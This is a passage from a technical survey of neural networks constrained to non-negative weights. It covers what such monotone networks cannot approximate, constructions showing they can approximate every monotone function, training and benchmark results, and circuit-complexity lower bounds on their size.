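In particular, the slope of the output N in x₁ is at least as large when x₂ = 1 as when x₂ = 0. Integrating this slope as x₁ goes from 0 to 1 gives N(1, 1) − N(0, 1) ≥ N(1, 0) − N(0, 0). (The earlier argument about kinks applies here too.) Rearranged, this is a condition on the four corners of the unit square:

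N(1, 1) + N(0, 0) ≥ N(1, 0) + N(0, 1).

For the maximum, the left side is 1 + 0 = 1 and the right side is 1 + 1 = 2, so the condition fails. If N is within ε of the maximum at all four corners, then 1 + 2ε ≥ 2 − 2ε, so ε is at least 1/4. The best approximation is again a linear function plus a constant, (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1/4, whose error never exceeds 1/4 on the square.

The bound of 1/4 also applies to the maximum of n numbers, since one can set all but two of them to 0. On a square with side length r, the bound becomes r/4, so the error grows with the range of the inputs.

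In a non-negative ReLU network, raising one input can make the output more sensitive to another input but never less. Such a network therefore cannot represent the maximum of x₁ and x₂, because raising x₂ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the maximum when x₁ is 0 but nothing when x₁ is 1. The same problem arises whenever two inputs can substitute for each other, as when two warning signs carry much the same information and the second should add little to a risk score.

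A classifier that needs only one cut-off can avoid the problem. For example, ReLU(x₁ − 1) + ReLU(x₂ − 1) is positive exactly when at least one input exceeds 1, so the network can detect whether the maximum is above 1 even though it can't compute the maximum itself. Adding a max-pooling layer lets the network compute the maximum directly, but the network can still represent only convex functions.

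Bakaev and colleagues use the same property of the Jacobian but prove their result differently. They call a gradient isotonic if none of its entries falls as the inputs rise, and prove layer by layer that non-negative ReLU networks have isotonic gradients. At kinks they use subgradients, the slopes of all the flat surfaces that touch the graph there without rising above it. Some convex functions, such as (x₂ − x₁)², don't have isotonic gradients, and some functions with isotonic gradients, such as x₁x₂, aren't convex.

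They then compare two parts of the unit square. Where x₁ is between 1/4 and 1/2 and x₂ is at most 1/4, the maximum is x₁, so its slope in x₁ is 1. Where x₁ is between 1/2 and 3/4 and x₂ is at least 3/4, the maximum is x₂, so its slope in x₁ is 0. If a network's average error over the square is ε, its slope in x₁ must be at least 1 − 512ε somewhere in the first part and at most 512ε somewhere in the second. Both coordinates are at least as large in the second part as in the first, so the network's slope can't be smaller there. Hence 1 − 512ε ≤ 512ε, so ε is at least 1/1024.

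This result adds to the corner argument, which does not rule out a network that is wrong at one corner and accurate nearly everywhere else. The four-point condition can also bound the average error, and it gives a much larger bound than the slope argument. The condition holds for any square with horizontal and vertical sides, including one with sides of length 1/2 and lower-left corner (a, b), where a and b are between 0 and 1/2. The maximum violates the condition on this square by 1/2 − |a − b|, so the sizes of the network's errors at the four corners must add up to at least that much. The average of 1/2 − |a − b| over all such squares is 1/3. As the square moves, its corners together cover the unit square evenly, so the average error is at least a quarter of 1/3, or 1/12. Bakaev and colleagues needed only some positive constant, which the slope argument provides.

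A function can be monotone and convex, have an isotonic gradient, and still be out of reach. With two inputs this can't happen for continuous piecewise linear functions that scale with their inputs, meaning f(cx) = c f(x) for every c ≥ 0. Bakaev and colleagues show that two hidden layers are enough to compute any such function that has all three properties. With three inputs, they found a counterexample, which one can write as

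max(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), x₁ + x₂ + x₃).

The proof represents each function by a solid whose corners are the gradients of the function's linear pieces. Adding two functions adds every point of one solid to every point of the other, and applying a ReLU expands the solid to the smallest convex solid that also contains the origin. The solid for this function is a pyramid with a square base, which no sequence of these steps can build from points with non-negative coordinates. The result concerns exact computation, and nobody yet has a complete description of the functions that non-negative ReLU networks can compute exactly.

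### Too few layers

Threshold units aren't convex, so neither of the last two limits applies to them. With one input, a single hidden layer of threshold units can fit any monotone data set, because each unit adds one upward step to the output. With two or more inputs, one hidden layer cannot fit every monotone data set, whereas an ordinary threshold network with one hidden layer can fit any data set.

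Mikulincer and Reichman give a small example with three data points:

- (2, 0) has the label 0.
- (0, 2) has the label 0.
- (1, 1) has the label 1.

No two of these points are comparable, so any labels are consistent with monotonicity. Mikulincer and Reichman argue that no non-negative threshold network with one hidden layer and a linear output fits all three. Their proof assumes that the output has no bias, and they describe adding one as straightforward. But a network with an output bias of −1 can fit the data. One hidden unit switches on when x₁ ≥ 1, another switches on when x₂ ≥ 1, and the output is their sum minus 1. This gives 0 at (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 1 at (1, 1).

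A fourth data point, (0, 0) with the label 0, repairs the counterexample. Consider the number entering a hidden unit before its activation. This number is a weighted sum plus a bias, so its value at (1, 1) is the average of its values at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The larger of those two values is therefore at least the value at (1, 1). The smaller one is at least the value at (0, 0), because raising an input never lowers the sum. A non-decreasing activation preserves both comparisons. Adding up the hidden units with non-negative output weights gives

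N(2, 0) + N(0, 2) ≥ N(1, 1) + N(0, 0).

An output bias adds the same amount to both sides, so it does not affect the inequality. The four labels would require 0 ≥ 1, so no such network fits them. However many hidden units the network has, its output must differ from at least one label by at least 1/4.

This proof works for any non-decreasing activation, including the sigmoid. According to Mikulincer and Reichman, *Monotone and partially monotone neural networks* (Daniels and Velikova, 2010) had already constructed a monotone function on the unit square that no two-layer non-negative sigmoid network can approximate with an error below 1/8. The inequality above gives the same bound for the minimum of two inputs. After halving the coordinates of the four points, the minimum is 0 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and 1/2 at (1/2, 1/2). A network within ε of these values must satisfy 2ε ≥ 1/2 − 2ε,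 so ε is at least 1/8.

One more hidden layer is enough to fit the four data points. Its single unit switches on only when both earlier units are on, and (1, 1) is the only data point where that happens.

### What causes each limit

One can find the cause of each limit by changing the activation or the depth and checking whether the limit remains.

| Function on [0, 1] or the unit square | Networks that miss it | Smallest possible worst-case error | Cause |
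|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | Every monotone network | 1/2 | The sign constraint itself |
| √x | Non-negative networks with convex activations, at any depth | 1/8 | The shape of the activation |
| max(x₁, x₂) | Non-negative networks with convex activations, at any depth | 1/4 | The shape of the activation |
| min(x₁, x₂) | Non-negative networks with one hidden layer | At least 1/8 | Too little depth |

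Non-negative networks cannot represent XOR with any activation or depth, because the sign constraint makes every such network monotone and XOR is not. The activation prevents a network from representing the square root or the maximum only in combination with the sign constraint. Bakaev and colleagues report that, without that constraint, ReLU networks with two hidden layers can compute every continuous piecewise linear function exactly.

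Non-negative threshold networks can approximate the minimum function with more layers, but non-negative ReLU networks can't at any depth, because they compute only convex functions and the minimum isn't convex.

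## How sign-constrained networks approximate every monotone function

Non-negative networks cannot approximate the square root, the maximum and the minimum because of their activations or their depth, so changing those can fix the problem. Several known changes each let the networks approximate every continuous monotone function on a closed, bounded region, though some of the proofs add mild smoothness conditions.

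### Maxima and minima

Sill's network, which he used to predict bond ratings, has no ordinary activations. Its first layer computes linear functions of the input with non-negative weights and free biases, and sorts them into groups. Each group outputs its largest value, and the network outputs the smallest of the group outputs:

N(x) = min over groups k of [ max over units j in group k of (w_kj · x + b_kj) ]

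Raising an input never lowers any of the linear functions, so it can't lower their maximum, or the minimum of several maxima. A maximum of linear functions is convex, and taking a minimum also allows concave bends. One group containing x₁ and x₂ gives max(x₁, x₂), while two groups with one unit each give min(x₁, x₂). Adding 1/16 to the minimum of 2x and (2x + 1)/3 gives a function within 1/16 of √x on [0, 1], which is half the maximum error of the best non-negative ReLU network.

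To approximate a monotone function f with bounded partial derivatives on the d-dimensional unit cube, Sill's universality proof covers the cube with evenly spaced grid points and assigns each point s a group of d + 1 units. One unit is the constant f(s). The others, one per coordinate r, are f(s) + γ(x_r − s_r). The group outputs exactly f(s) when x ≤ s in every coordinate. The slope γ is steep enough that the group outputs more than the maximum of f when x is at least one grid step past s in any coordinate.

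Now let s⁻ and s⁺ be the bottom and top corners of the grid cell containing x.

- The group for s⁺ outputs f(s⁺), since x ≤ s⁺. So N(x) ≤ f(s⁺).
- If a grid point s satisfies s⁻ ≤ s, its group outputs at least f(s), which is at least f(s⁻) because f is monotone.
- For any other grid point, x is at least a full step past it in some coordinate, so its group outputs more than the maximum of f.

N(x) therefore lies between f(s⁻) and f(s⁺), and f(x) does too because f is monotone. The two corner values approach each other as the grid gets finer.

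Min-max networks are hard to train because a single linear unit determines the output for each input, and only that unit's weights receive a gradient. In *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks*, Igel (2023) calls a unit silent if it never determines the output on the training data. A silent unit will probably stay silent. Igel found that only a small fraction of units were active after training, so the network fits the data with far fewer linear pieces than it has units.

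Igel's remedy replaces the maximum with a smooth version, (1/β) ln(e^(βz₁) + … + e^(βzₙ)), and the minimum with the same formula with −β in place of β. Both are strictly increasing in every argument, so every unit gets some gradient. The smooth maximum exceeds the true one by at most ln(n)/β, which is 0.18 for six units and β = 10. Since this error shrinks to zero as β grows, the smooth network can still approximate every function that Sill's can.

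Alavi and colleagues extend Sill's design in their Max-Monotone Networks. Each group's maximum passes through a small one-input network with non-negative weights before the final minimum. They also add a branch that receives only the largest coordinate of the input. If the small networks compute the identity and the extra branch outputs a large constant, the network reduces to Sill's, so the new design is at least as expressive.

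Alavi and colleagues trained these networks as safety certificates for systems with up to 13,659 state variables. In the 13,659-variable example, a state is unsafe when any coordinate exceeds π/8, so the largest coordinate alone separates safe states from unsafe ones. The example is therefore weaker evidence that these networks can learn complicated functions than its dimension suggests.

*Target-Clamped Contrastive Learning in Nonlinear Resistive Networks with Monotone Elements* (2026) applies the idea to analogue hardware. The resistive circuits it studies cannot implement a min-max function directly, so it constructs a circuit that implements a smooth approximation of one.

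### One hidden layer per input

Daniels and Velikova showed in 2010 that deep sign-constrained networks can approximate every monotone function using ordinary threshold or sigmoid units. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2022) reprints the proof, which adds one input at a time.

Suppose f is positive and strictly increasing. The levels v > 0 with f(x) ≥ v form an interval of length f(x), so we can approximate f(x) by choosing levels v₁ < v₂ < … and adding v_(i+1) − v_i for each level v_i that f(x) reaches. These increments are positive, so they can serve as output weights. The remaining step is to build a non-negative network that detects whether f(x) ≥ v for a given level v.

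With one input, a single threshold unit can check whether f(x) ≥ v by switching on at the point where f reaches v. With two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) ≥ v exactly when x₂ ≥ g(x₁), where g(x₁) is the value of x₂ needed to reach v. A larger x₁ reduces the x₂ needed, so g is decreasing and −g is increasing. By the one-input case, one hidden layer can approximate −g, and a threshold unit in the next layer can check whether x₂ − g(x₁) ≥ 0. If f = x₁x₂, for example, then g(x₁) = v/x₁, so the network approximates −v/x₁ with a staircase, adds x₂ and checks the sign. The first layer must also pass x₂ along, which it can do by approximating x₂ with another fine staircase.

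Repeating this step gives d hidden layers for d inputs. The result also holds for sigmoids because a sigmoid with large weights is close to a threshold.

### Four layers are enough

Mikulincer and Reichman proved that four layers of non-negative weights, with threshold units in the three hidden layers, can fit any monotone data set exactly, whatever the input dimension. A data set with distinct points x₁, …, xₙ and labels y₁, …, yₙ is monotone if y_i ≤ y_j whenever x_i ≤ x_j.

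We first number the points so that their labels never decrease. If two points have the same label and one is below the other, the lower one comes first. If any label is negative, we add a constant to all the labels to make them non-negative.

1. *First hidden layer, dn units.* For each data point and each coordinate, one unit is on when the input is at least as large as the data point in that coordinate.
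2. *Second hidden layer, n units.* Unit i adds up the d first-layer units for x_i and is on when all of them are on, which means x_i ≤ x.
3. *Third hidden layer, n units.* Unit i is on when at least one of the second-layer units i, i + 1, …, n is on.
4. *Output.* The weight on third-layer unit i is y_i − y_(i−1), with y₀ = 0. The ordering of the labels makes every weight non-negative.

At the data point x_j, second-layer unit j is on, because x_j ≤ x_j. No later second-layer unit is on, because the numbering rules out x_i ≤ x_j for i > j. Third-layer units 1 to j are therefore on and the rest are off, so the output is y₁ + (y₂ − y₁) + … + (y_j − y_(j−1)) = y_j. The hidden layers have dn + 2n neurons in total.

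For example, let the points be (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), with labels 1, 2 and 4. The network has 12 hidden neurons and output weights 1, 1 and 2.

| Input | Second hidden layer | Third hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| (2, 1), not in the data | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 4 |

On a new input, the network outputs the highest label of any data point at or below it, or 0 if there is none.

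The third hidden layer prevents double counting. Suppose (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all have the label 1. If the second layer fed the output directly, the units for the first two points would each need a weight of 1. Both units are also on at (1, 1), so the unit for that point would need a weight of −1, which the sign constraint forbids. Mikulincer and Reichman leave open whether some other construction needs only three layers.

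If every pair of data points is comparable, three layers and 2n neurons are enough, and even one hidden layer of n units will do. In increasing order, each point exceeds all earlier ones in some coordinate, so one threshold on that coordinate separates it from them, and the output weights can stay the same.

To approximate a continuous function f, they fit the network to the values of f on a grid. At any x, both the network and f lie between the values of f at the bottom and top corners of the grid cell, as in Sill's proof. If f is L-Lipschitz, a grid spacing of ε/(L√d) keeps those two values within ε of each other. There are about (L√d/ε)^d grid points and d + 2 neurons for each, so the network has

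(d + 2)(L√d/ε)^d neurons.

With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, this gives:

| Inputs d | Neurons |
|---|---|
| 2 | 800 |
| 3 | about 26,000 |
| 5 | about 39 million |
| 10 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |

For two inputs, the formula assumes 14.1 grid points per side. Rounding up to 15 gives 900 neurons.

The network outputs the value of f at the bottom corner of the cell, so its output is never too high and at most ε too low. Adding ε/2 to the output halves the worst error, so a grid twice as coarse achieves the same accuracy. With ten inputs, this makes the network about 1,000 times smaller, but it still needs about 10¹³ neurons.

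The four-layer construction is much shallower than Daniels and Velikova's but not much smaller, because both depend on a grid. Sill's proof also uses a grid, with d + 1 units for every grid point. These sizes are worst-case upper bounds, and a particular function may need far fewer neurons.

### ReLU and its reflection

Threshold units have zero slope everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent cannot train them. Sigmoids can be trained, but they level off on both sides, which makes training slow and limits the network to bounded functions. Such a network cannot continue a rising trend beyond its training data. These problems led researchers back to ReLU-like activations, which had to be modified because, with non-negative weights, they produce only convex functions.

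Runje and Shankaranarayana's solution was to mix three activations within each layer. For the ReLU, these are:

- max(0, z), the ReLU itself, which is convex.
- min(0, z), its reflection through the origin, which is concave.
- z clipped to lie between −1 and 1, which is bounded.

In general, the reflection of an activation σ is −σ(−z). It is non-decreasing whenever σ is, but levels off on the opposite side.

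Runje and Shankaranarayana called the bounded activation crucial. Their universality proof uses only that activation, rescaling it to approximate a threshold and then applying Daniels and Velikova's theorem. They argued that the convex and concave activations alone could not approximate a sigmoid, for example, which is true with one hidden layer. In such a network, each unit contributes a non-negative slope that either only rises or only falls as the input increases. Because a sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, the rising slopes must be near 0 at the right end and the falling slopes must be near 0 at the left end. Those ends are where the slopes are largest, so they are near 0 everywhere, and the network cannot match the sigmoid's steeper middle.

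With two hidden layers the argument fails. The function

max(0, 1 + min(0, αz))

is 0 up to z = −1/α, climbs to 1 at z = 0 and stays there. For large α it is close to a threshold, and all its weights are non-negative.

Sartor and colleagues generalized this observation by proving that four layers of non-negative weights can fit any monotone data set if the activations in the three hidden layers saturate on alternating sides. An activation saturates on the left if it approaches a finite limit as z goes to −∞, and on the right if it does so as z goes to +∞. The ReLU saturates on the left and its reflection on the right, so the hidden layers can, for example, use ReLU, reflected ReLU and ReLU, in that order.

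A version of the proof also works for these two activations, with the same dn + 2n neurons and the same numbering of the data points.

1. *First hidden layer.* For each data point x_i and coordinate r, a ReLU computes how far the input exceeds x_i in that coordinate, or 0 if it doesn't.
2. *Second hidden layer.* Unit i computes min(0, −1 + λS_i), where S_i is the sum of the d first-layer values for x_i. If x ≤ x_i, then S_i = 0 and the unit outputs −1. At every later data point S_i is positive, so the unit outputs 0 if λ is large enough.
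3. *Third hidden layer.* Unit i is a ReLU that adds 1 to the sum of second-layer units 1 to i − 1. At data point x_i and every later one, all those units output 0, so unit i outputs 1. At an earlier data point x_k, second-layer unit k outputs −1 and none of the others is positive, so unit i outputs 0.

At the data points, the third layer is now the same as in Mikulincer and Reichman's network, and the same output weights complete the fit. The grid argument then extends the result to continuous functions.

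The alternation matters because each layer's output must depend only on whether any of its inputs is non-zero, not on how large they are. ReLU outputs are never negative, so they can only raise the next unit's input, and that unit must level off as its input rises. Its outputs are never positive, so the unit after it must level off as its input falls.

It also follows that Runje and Shankaranarayana's networks don't need their third activation, provided they have enough layers.

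### Non-positive weights

The sign-flipping described earlier also lets plain ReLU networks approximate every monotone function, as Sartor and colleagues showed, with non-positive weights in all four layers. Take two successive layers with weight matrices −A and −B, where A and B have no negative entries, and an activation σ between them. Then

−B σ(−Ax + b) = B [−σ(−(Ax − b))].

The expression in brackets is the reflected σ, applied to Ax − b. So two non-positive layers with a ReLU between them compute the same function as two non-negative layers with a reflected ReLU between them.

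A four-layer network has three hidden activations. Rewriting the first two weight layers reflects the first activation, and rewriting the last two reflects the third. The middle activation lies between the two pairs, so it doesn't change. The resulting network has non-negative weights, and its activations are reflected ReLU, ReLU and reflected ReLU, which satisfies the alternation condition.

Sartor and colleagues leave open whether activations that don't saturate, such as the leaky ReLU, can be universal too. For a fixed depth and a fixed leak, they can't, which follows from the sum over paths. Suppose every activation slope is between α and 1, and there are H hidden layers. Each path's contribution to the derivative can then vary by a factor of at most 1/α^H, and so can the derivative itself, so the network can't be nearly flat on one half of an interval and steep on the other. The resulting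 error may still be negligible. For the function that is 0 up to x = 1/2 and then rises linearly to 1 at x = 1, the argument gives an error of at least α^H/(2 + 2α^H), which is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ for α = 0.01 and three hidden layers.

### Keeping the weights non-negative during training

A universality theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. The methods already mentioned for keeping weights non-negative affect this search in different ways. Below, w is the weight and z is the free parameter that training adjusts.

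- *Exponential, w = e^z.* Sill used this. The gradient for z is the gradient for w multiplied by w, so small weights change slowly and never reach zero.
- *Square, w = z².* Daniels and Velikova used this, as does Bahmani. The multiplier is 2z, so a weight that lands exactly on zero stays there.
- *Absolute value, w = |z|.* The gradient keeps its full size, but its sign flips when z crosses zero.
- *Resetting negative weights to zero.* There is no separate parameter, and a weight can leave zero again if a later gradient pushes it up.

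According to *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness* (2019), the choice can strongly affect whether training converges, and its effect depends on the function to be learned.

Non-negative weights also cause problems at the start of training. Standard initialisation draws weights symmetrically around zero, so positive and negative terms roughly cancel in each sum. Taking absolute values to make the weights non-negative removes this cancellation. For example, in a sigmoid layer with 128 outputs and 128 inputs of about 0.5 each, Glorot initialisation, a common scheme, gives an average absolute weight of about 0.077. Each unit then receives a sum of about 4.9, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.007, compared with 0.25 at zero. The next layer receives inputs close to 1, so its slopes are even smaller.

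Sartor and colleagues measured this effect on networks 128 neurons wide, learning the function x + cos(x). They averaged the size of the output's gradient with respect to the parameters over 20 random initialisations. For non-negative sigmoid networks, the average was 0.0019 with four layers and 0.00099 with ten. For non-negative ReLU networks, it instead grew from 3.54 to 3,311. With ReLU6, a ReLU capped at 6, every gradient was zero and the network could not learn.

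Their alternative leaves the weights unconstrained. It splits each weight matrix W into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻, and computes

W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b.

Since σ(−x) falls as x rises, multiplying it by a negative weight gives an increasing function. The sign of each weight determines whether the network uses the activation or its reflection, so the designer doesn't have to fix their sequence in advance. The average gradient grew from 0.010 with four layers to 1.26 with ten, a much smaller increase than in the non-negative ReLU networks.

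### Benchmark results

Sartor and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on five datasets. COMPAS contains criminal records, and Blog Feedback is used to predict the number of comments on blog posts. The other three concern loan defaults, the fuel consumption of cars and heart disease. The table gives error for the blog comment and fuel consumption tasks, and accuracy for the three classification tasks.

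| Method | COMPAS | Loan defaults | Heart disease | Blog error | Car error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 75% | 0.163 | 10.14 |
| Non-negative sigmoid network | 69.3% | 65.2% | 89% | 0.154 | 10.31 |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana | 69.2% | 65.3% | 89% | 0.154 | 8.37 |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% | 0.149 | 7.34 |
| Monotone inputs | 4 of 13 | 5 of 28 | 2 of 13 | 8 of 280 | 3 of 7 |

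The newest method has the best score on every dataset, but on the first two it leads the plain sigmoid network by only 0.2 percentage points. In Runje and Shankaranarayana's comparison, a non-negative network scored 67.3% on COMPAS and had an error of 0.168 on the blog data. The version that Sartor and colleagues tested scored 2 points higher on COMPAS, and its error on the blog data was 0.014 lower. These differences between two versions of the baseline are larger than the new architecture's gain on either dataset.

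The larger gains are on the car and heart disease datasets, which have only a few hundred examples each, so five points of accuracy on heart disease is a handful of patients. Runje and Shankaranarayana also ran each experiment ten times and reported only the best five runs, which inflates their averages and understates the variation between runs.

Most inputs in these datasets are unconstrained, and in the blog data only about 3% are monotone. Igel warns that the way a model handles the unconstrained inputs can mask how well its monotone part works. The benchmarks are decent evidence that ReLU-based monotone networks can match or beat older designs, and that they can be small. Runje and Shankaranarayana's network for loan defaults needed 177 parameters, against 8,502 for the non-negative network in their comparison. The benchmarks provide little evidence about functions that are monotone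 in many inputs, where the worst-case sizes above grow fastest.

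## How much larger a monotone network must be

Non-negative networks with suitable activations can approximate every continuous monotone function, but the constructions in the last section are enormous. Smaller constructions might exist, and ruling them out requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no network below a certain size is enough. The strongest lower bounds come from Boolean circuit theory.

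### Circuits without NOT gates

A Boolean circuit computes with bits, using AND, OR and NOT gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The circuit's size is its number of gates. A monotone circuit has only AND and OR gates, so raising an input from 0 to 1 never lowers its output. Every monotone function of bits has a monotone circuit, but that circuit may have to be far larger than one with NOT gates.

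Razborov found the first example in 1985. The input is a graph with n vertices on the left and n on the right, described by n² bits, one for each possible edge between the two sides. The output is 1 if the graph has a perfect matching, meaning that its edges can pair every left vertex with a different right vertex. Circuits with NOT gates need only polynomially many gates for this. Razborov proved that monotone circuits need at least n^Ω(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial. (Ω means "at least some constant times", and o(1) below stands for a term that shrinks to zero as n grows.)

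*Monotone Circuit Complexity of Matching* (Cavalar, Göös and colleagues, 2025) raised the bound to an exponential 2^(n^(1/3−o(1))). A recent theorem by Rao implies a higher bound of 2^Ω(√n). Andrades (2026) uses the same theorem for a related problem in *Circuit Complexity of CLIQUE with a Logarithmic Negation Budget*.

Half of the inputs in Cavalar and colleagues' proof are random perfect matchings with no other edges. The other half are made by colouring the 2n vertices red or blue at random, with an odd number of each, and joining every left vertex to every right vertex of the same colour. These graphs have many edges but no perfect matching, because an odd number of red vertices cannot pair off among themselves.

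1. On this mix, a small monotone circuit does hardly better than a short list of partial matchings that accepts a graph if the graph contains at least one of them. "Short" means at most r^ℓ partial matchings with ℓ edges, for some r much smaller than n.
2. A short list does hardly better than a coin toss. A random perfect matching contains a given partial matching with ℓ edges with probability at most (e/n)^ℓ, so the list misses almost all the perfect matchings. The only exception is a list that includes the empty matching, which accepts every graph and is therefore wrong on the other half.

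Éva Tardos found the first exponential gap in 1988, for a different function. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another, and a colouring gives different colours to any two joined vertices. Alon and Boppana had shown that, for suitable k, monotone circuits need exponential size to distinguish graphs with a clique of k vertices from graphs that can be coloured with k − 1 colours. Tardos's function is monotone, and its value always lies between the size of the largest clique and the smallest possible number of colours. Any circuit that computes it can distinguish the two kinds of graph, so a monotone circuit for it must be exponentially large, while a circuit with NOT gates needs only polynomial size.

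### From circuits to networks

Each gate corresponds to one threshold neuron. An AND neuron switches on when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, and an OR neuron when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. A NOT neuron switches on when −x ≥ 0, and is the only one of the three that needs a negative weight.

Mikulincer and Reichman used this correspondence to compare non-negative threshold networks with free ones, whose weights can have any sign. They first had to extend Tardos's function f from bits to real inputs between 0 and 1 while keeping it monotone. Their extension sets each bit i to 1 with probability xᵢ, independently of the others, and takes the average value of f. For example, the OR of two bits becomes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The slope in xᵢ is the average amount by which f rises when bit i goes from 0 to 1, which is never negative because f is monotone.

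To prove the lower bound, suppose a non-negative threshold network is always within less than 1/2 of the extended function. When the inputs are bits, f is a whole number, so rounding the network's output gives exactly f. A monotone circuit of polynomial size can replace each threshold neuron with non-negative weights. These replacements produce a monotone circuit for f that is only polynomially larger than the network. By Tardos's theorem, this circuit must be exponentially large, so the network must have at least exp(d^α) neurons, where d is the number of inputs and α is some positive constant.

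To show that a free network can be small, they estimate the average by sampling.

1. Round each input to a limited number of binary digits, which leaves finitely many possible inputs.
2. Draw polynomially many random bit vectors with the right probabilities, compute f on each with the small circuit, and average the results.
3. For any one input, the chance of a large error shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. With enough samples, the chances for all the rounded inputs add up to less than 1, so some fixed choice of the random numbers works for every input. Build those numbers into the network.

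A free network with polynomially many neurons can therefore approximate the extended function everywhere to within any fixed error, but a non-negative network needs exponentially many to get its error below 1/2.

When Mikulincer and Reichman wrote their paper, Razborov's bound was the best known for perfect matching, so using matching instead would have given a weaker result. Rao's theorem now gives an exponential gap for matching too. Since d = n², a non-negative threshold network needs at least 2^Ω(d^(1/4)) neurons to compute matching.

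Rao's theorem also shows that tolerating much larger errors doesn't help. A monotone circuit needs size 2^Ω(q/√r) to tell graphs with a matching of r edges from graphs with no matching of q edges. Suppose a non-negative threshold network estimates the number of edges in a graph's largest matching, which ranges from 0 to n. Always answering n/2 gives an error of at most n/2, but the network needs 2^Ω(√n) neurons to keep its error below 0.4n on every graph. With errors that small, its output is above 0.6n for every graph with a perfect matching and below 0.6n for every graph whose largest matching has fewer than 0.2n edges. It therefore tells these graphs apart, and the theorem applies with r = n and q = 0.2n.

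The extra size comes from the sign constraint, not from monotonicity. On binary inputs, the small unconstrained network computes exactly the same monotone function as the far larger network with non-negative weights.

### Fitting a list of points

The gap is smaller for a much more ordinary task, fitting n labelled data points exactly. Suppose each point is at least as large as the one before in every coordinate, and the labels are strictly increasing. Mikulincer and Reichman proved that a threshold network with non-negative weights then needs a wide first layer to fit the labels, however many layers follow.

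As one moves up the list, first-layer units can switch on but never off. At least one unit must switch on between consecutive points, because otherwise the later layers would receive the same values for both and give the same output. There are n − 1 such steps, so the first layer needs at least n − 1 units. Mikulincer and Reichman state the bound as n, but every unit can be off at the first point if the output bias supplies its label. For example, two points with labels 0 and 1 need only one unit.

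In a free network, k first-layer units can switch on and off in up to 2^k combinations, but in a non-negative network at most k + 1 combinations can occur along an increasing list of points. Mikulincer and Reichman report that free threshold networks can fit n points with √n neurons, up to a constant factor and a term that depends on how close together the points are. For 10,000 points, √n is 100, while a non-negative network needs at least 9,999 first-layer units.

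This gap exists only if the network must fit every label exactly. If the labels lie between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.01 is acceptable, a staircase with 50 levels is enough, and it takes 49 units regardless of the number of points.

### Lower bounds from linear programs

Threshold units output only 0 or 1, but most networks compute with continuous values. In *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations*, Hertrich and Loho (2024) proved lower bounds on the size of maxout networks, in which each neuron outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. If the weights are unrestricted, a maxout network with two linear functions per neuron is equivalent to a ReLU network of about the same size. If the weights must be non-negative, maxout networks are more powerful, because they can compute the maximum of two numbers and ReLU networks can't.

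The functions they study give the best value in an optimisation problem. In the matching problem, the inputs are weights on the edges of a graph with n vertices, and the output is the largest total weight of any matching. Each matching can be represented as a point with coordinate 1 for every edge it uses and 0 for every other edge. The smallest convex solid containing these points is a polytope, and the largest total weight is the maximum of a linear function over it.

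The extension complexity of a polytope is the smallest number of linear inequalities that can describe it when extra variables are allowed. For example, the condition |x₁| + … + |x_d| ≤ 1 takes 2^d inequalities without extra variables, one for each choice of signs. With an extra variable yᵢ for each coordinate, 2d + 1 are enough: −yᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ yᵢ for every i, and y₁ + … + y_d ≤ 1. For d = 20, this reduces the number of inequalities from 1,048,576 to 41.

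Hertrich and Loho proved that a non-negative maxout network with s neurons gives a description of the polytope that uses at most 2s inequalities. Each neuron becomes a variable that must be at least as large as each of its two linear functions. The variables may be larger than the neurons' true values, but with non-negative weights this can only raise later variables, so the output variable never falls below the true output. The inequalities therefore describe exactly the points on or above the function's graph. A standard duality argument turns this into a description of the polytope with the same number of inequalities.

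Rothvoß had already shown that the matching polytope has extension complexity 2^Ω(n), although a polynomial-time algorithm solves the matching problem. Any non-negative maxout network for the problem therefore has exponential size. If the network may overestimate the best value by a factor of up to 1 + ε, the bound is 2^Ω(min(n, 1/ε)). For a fixed ε such as 0.05, this bound stops growing once n is large, so it doesn't rule out polynomial-size networks.

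The same bounds apply to input-convex networks, which can have negative weights on the original inputs but nowhere else. Hertrich and Loho showed that allowing these negative weights does not reduce the number of maxout neurons needed to compute a monotone function. One can remove the negative weights from a neuron by moving a linear term out of the maximum. For example, max(x₂ − x₁, 0) equals max(x₂, x₁) − x₁, and later neurons can include the −x₁ in their own weights on the inputs. Repeating this moves all the negative weights to the output neuron, where they can't remain if the function is monotone.

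The matching bound did not establish a gap, because nobody knows whether a free network of polynomial size can compute the best matching value exactly for all real weights. *Tropical Circuits with Scalar Multiplication Gates* (Hertrich and Stargalla, 2026) gives the first gap. The network receives a weight for every possible one-way link between n nodes and outputs the largest total weight of a set of links that forms a tree with a fixed root. Free networks can do this with O(n³) neurons (at most a constant times n³), while non-negative and input-convex maxout networks need 2^Ω(n).

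The tree polytope has a small extension complexity, so they needed a different method. They showed that a small network would split the polytope into a few simple pieces, each of which could contain only a tiny share of the possible trees. Black, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two Linear Programs are Better than One*, later found a second gap, between O(n⁸) and 2^Ω(n), for a problem about cutting a graph into two parts, each with an odd number of vertices. They also proved that some problems with polynomial-time algorithms need exponentially large networks even when the weights are unrestricted.

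### Depth

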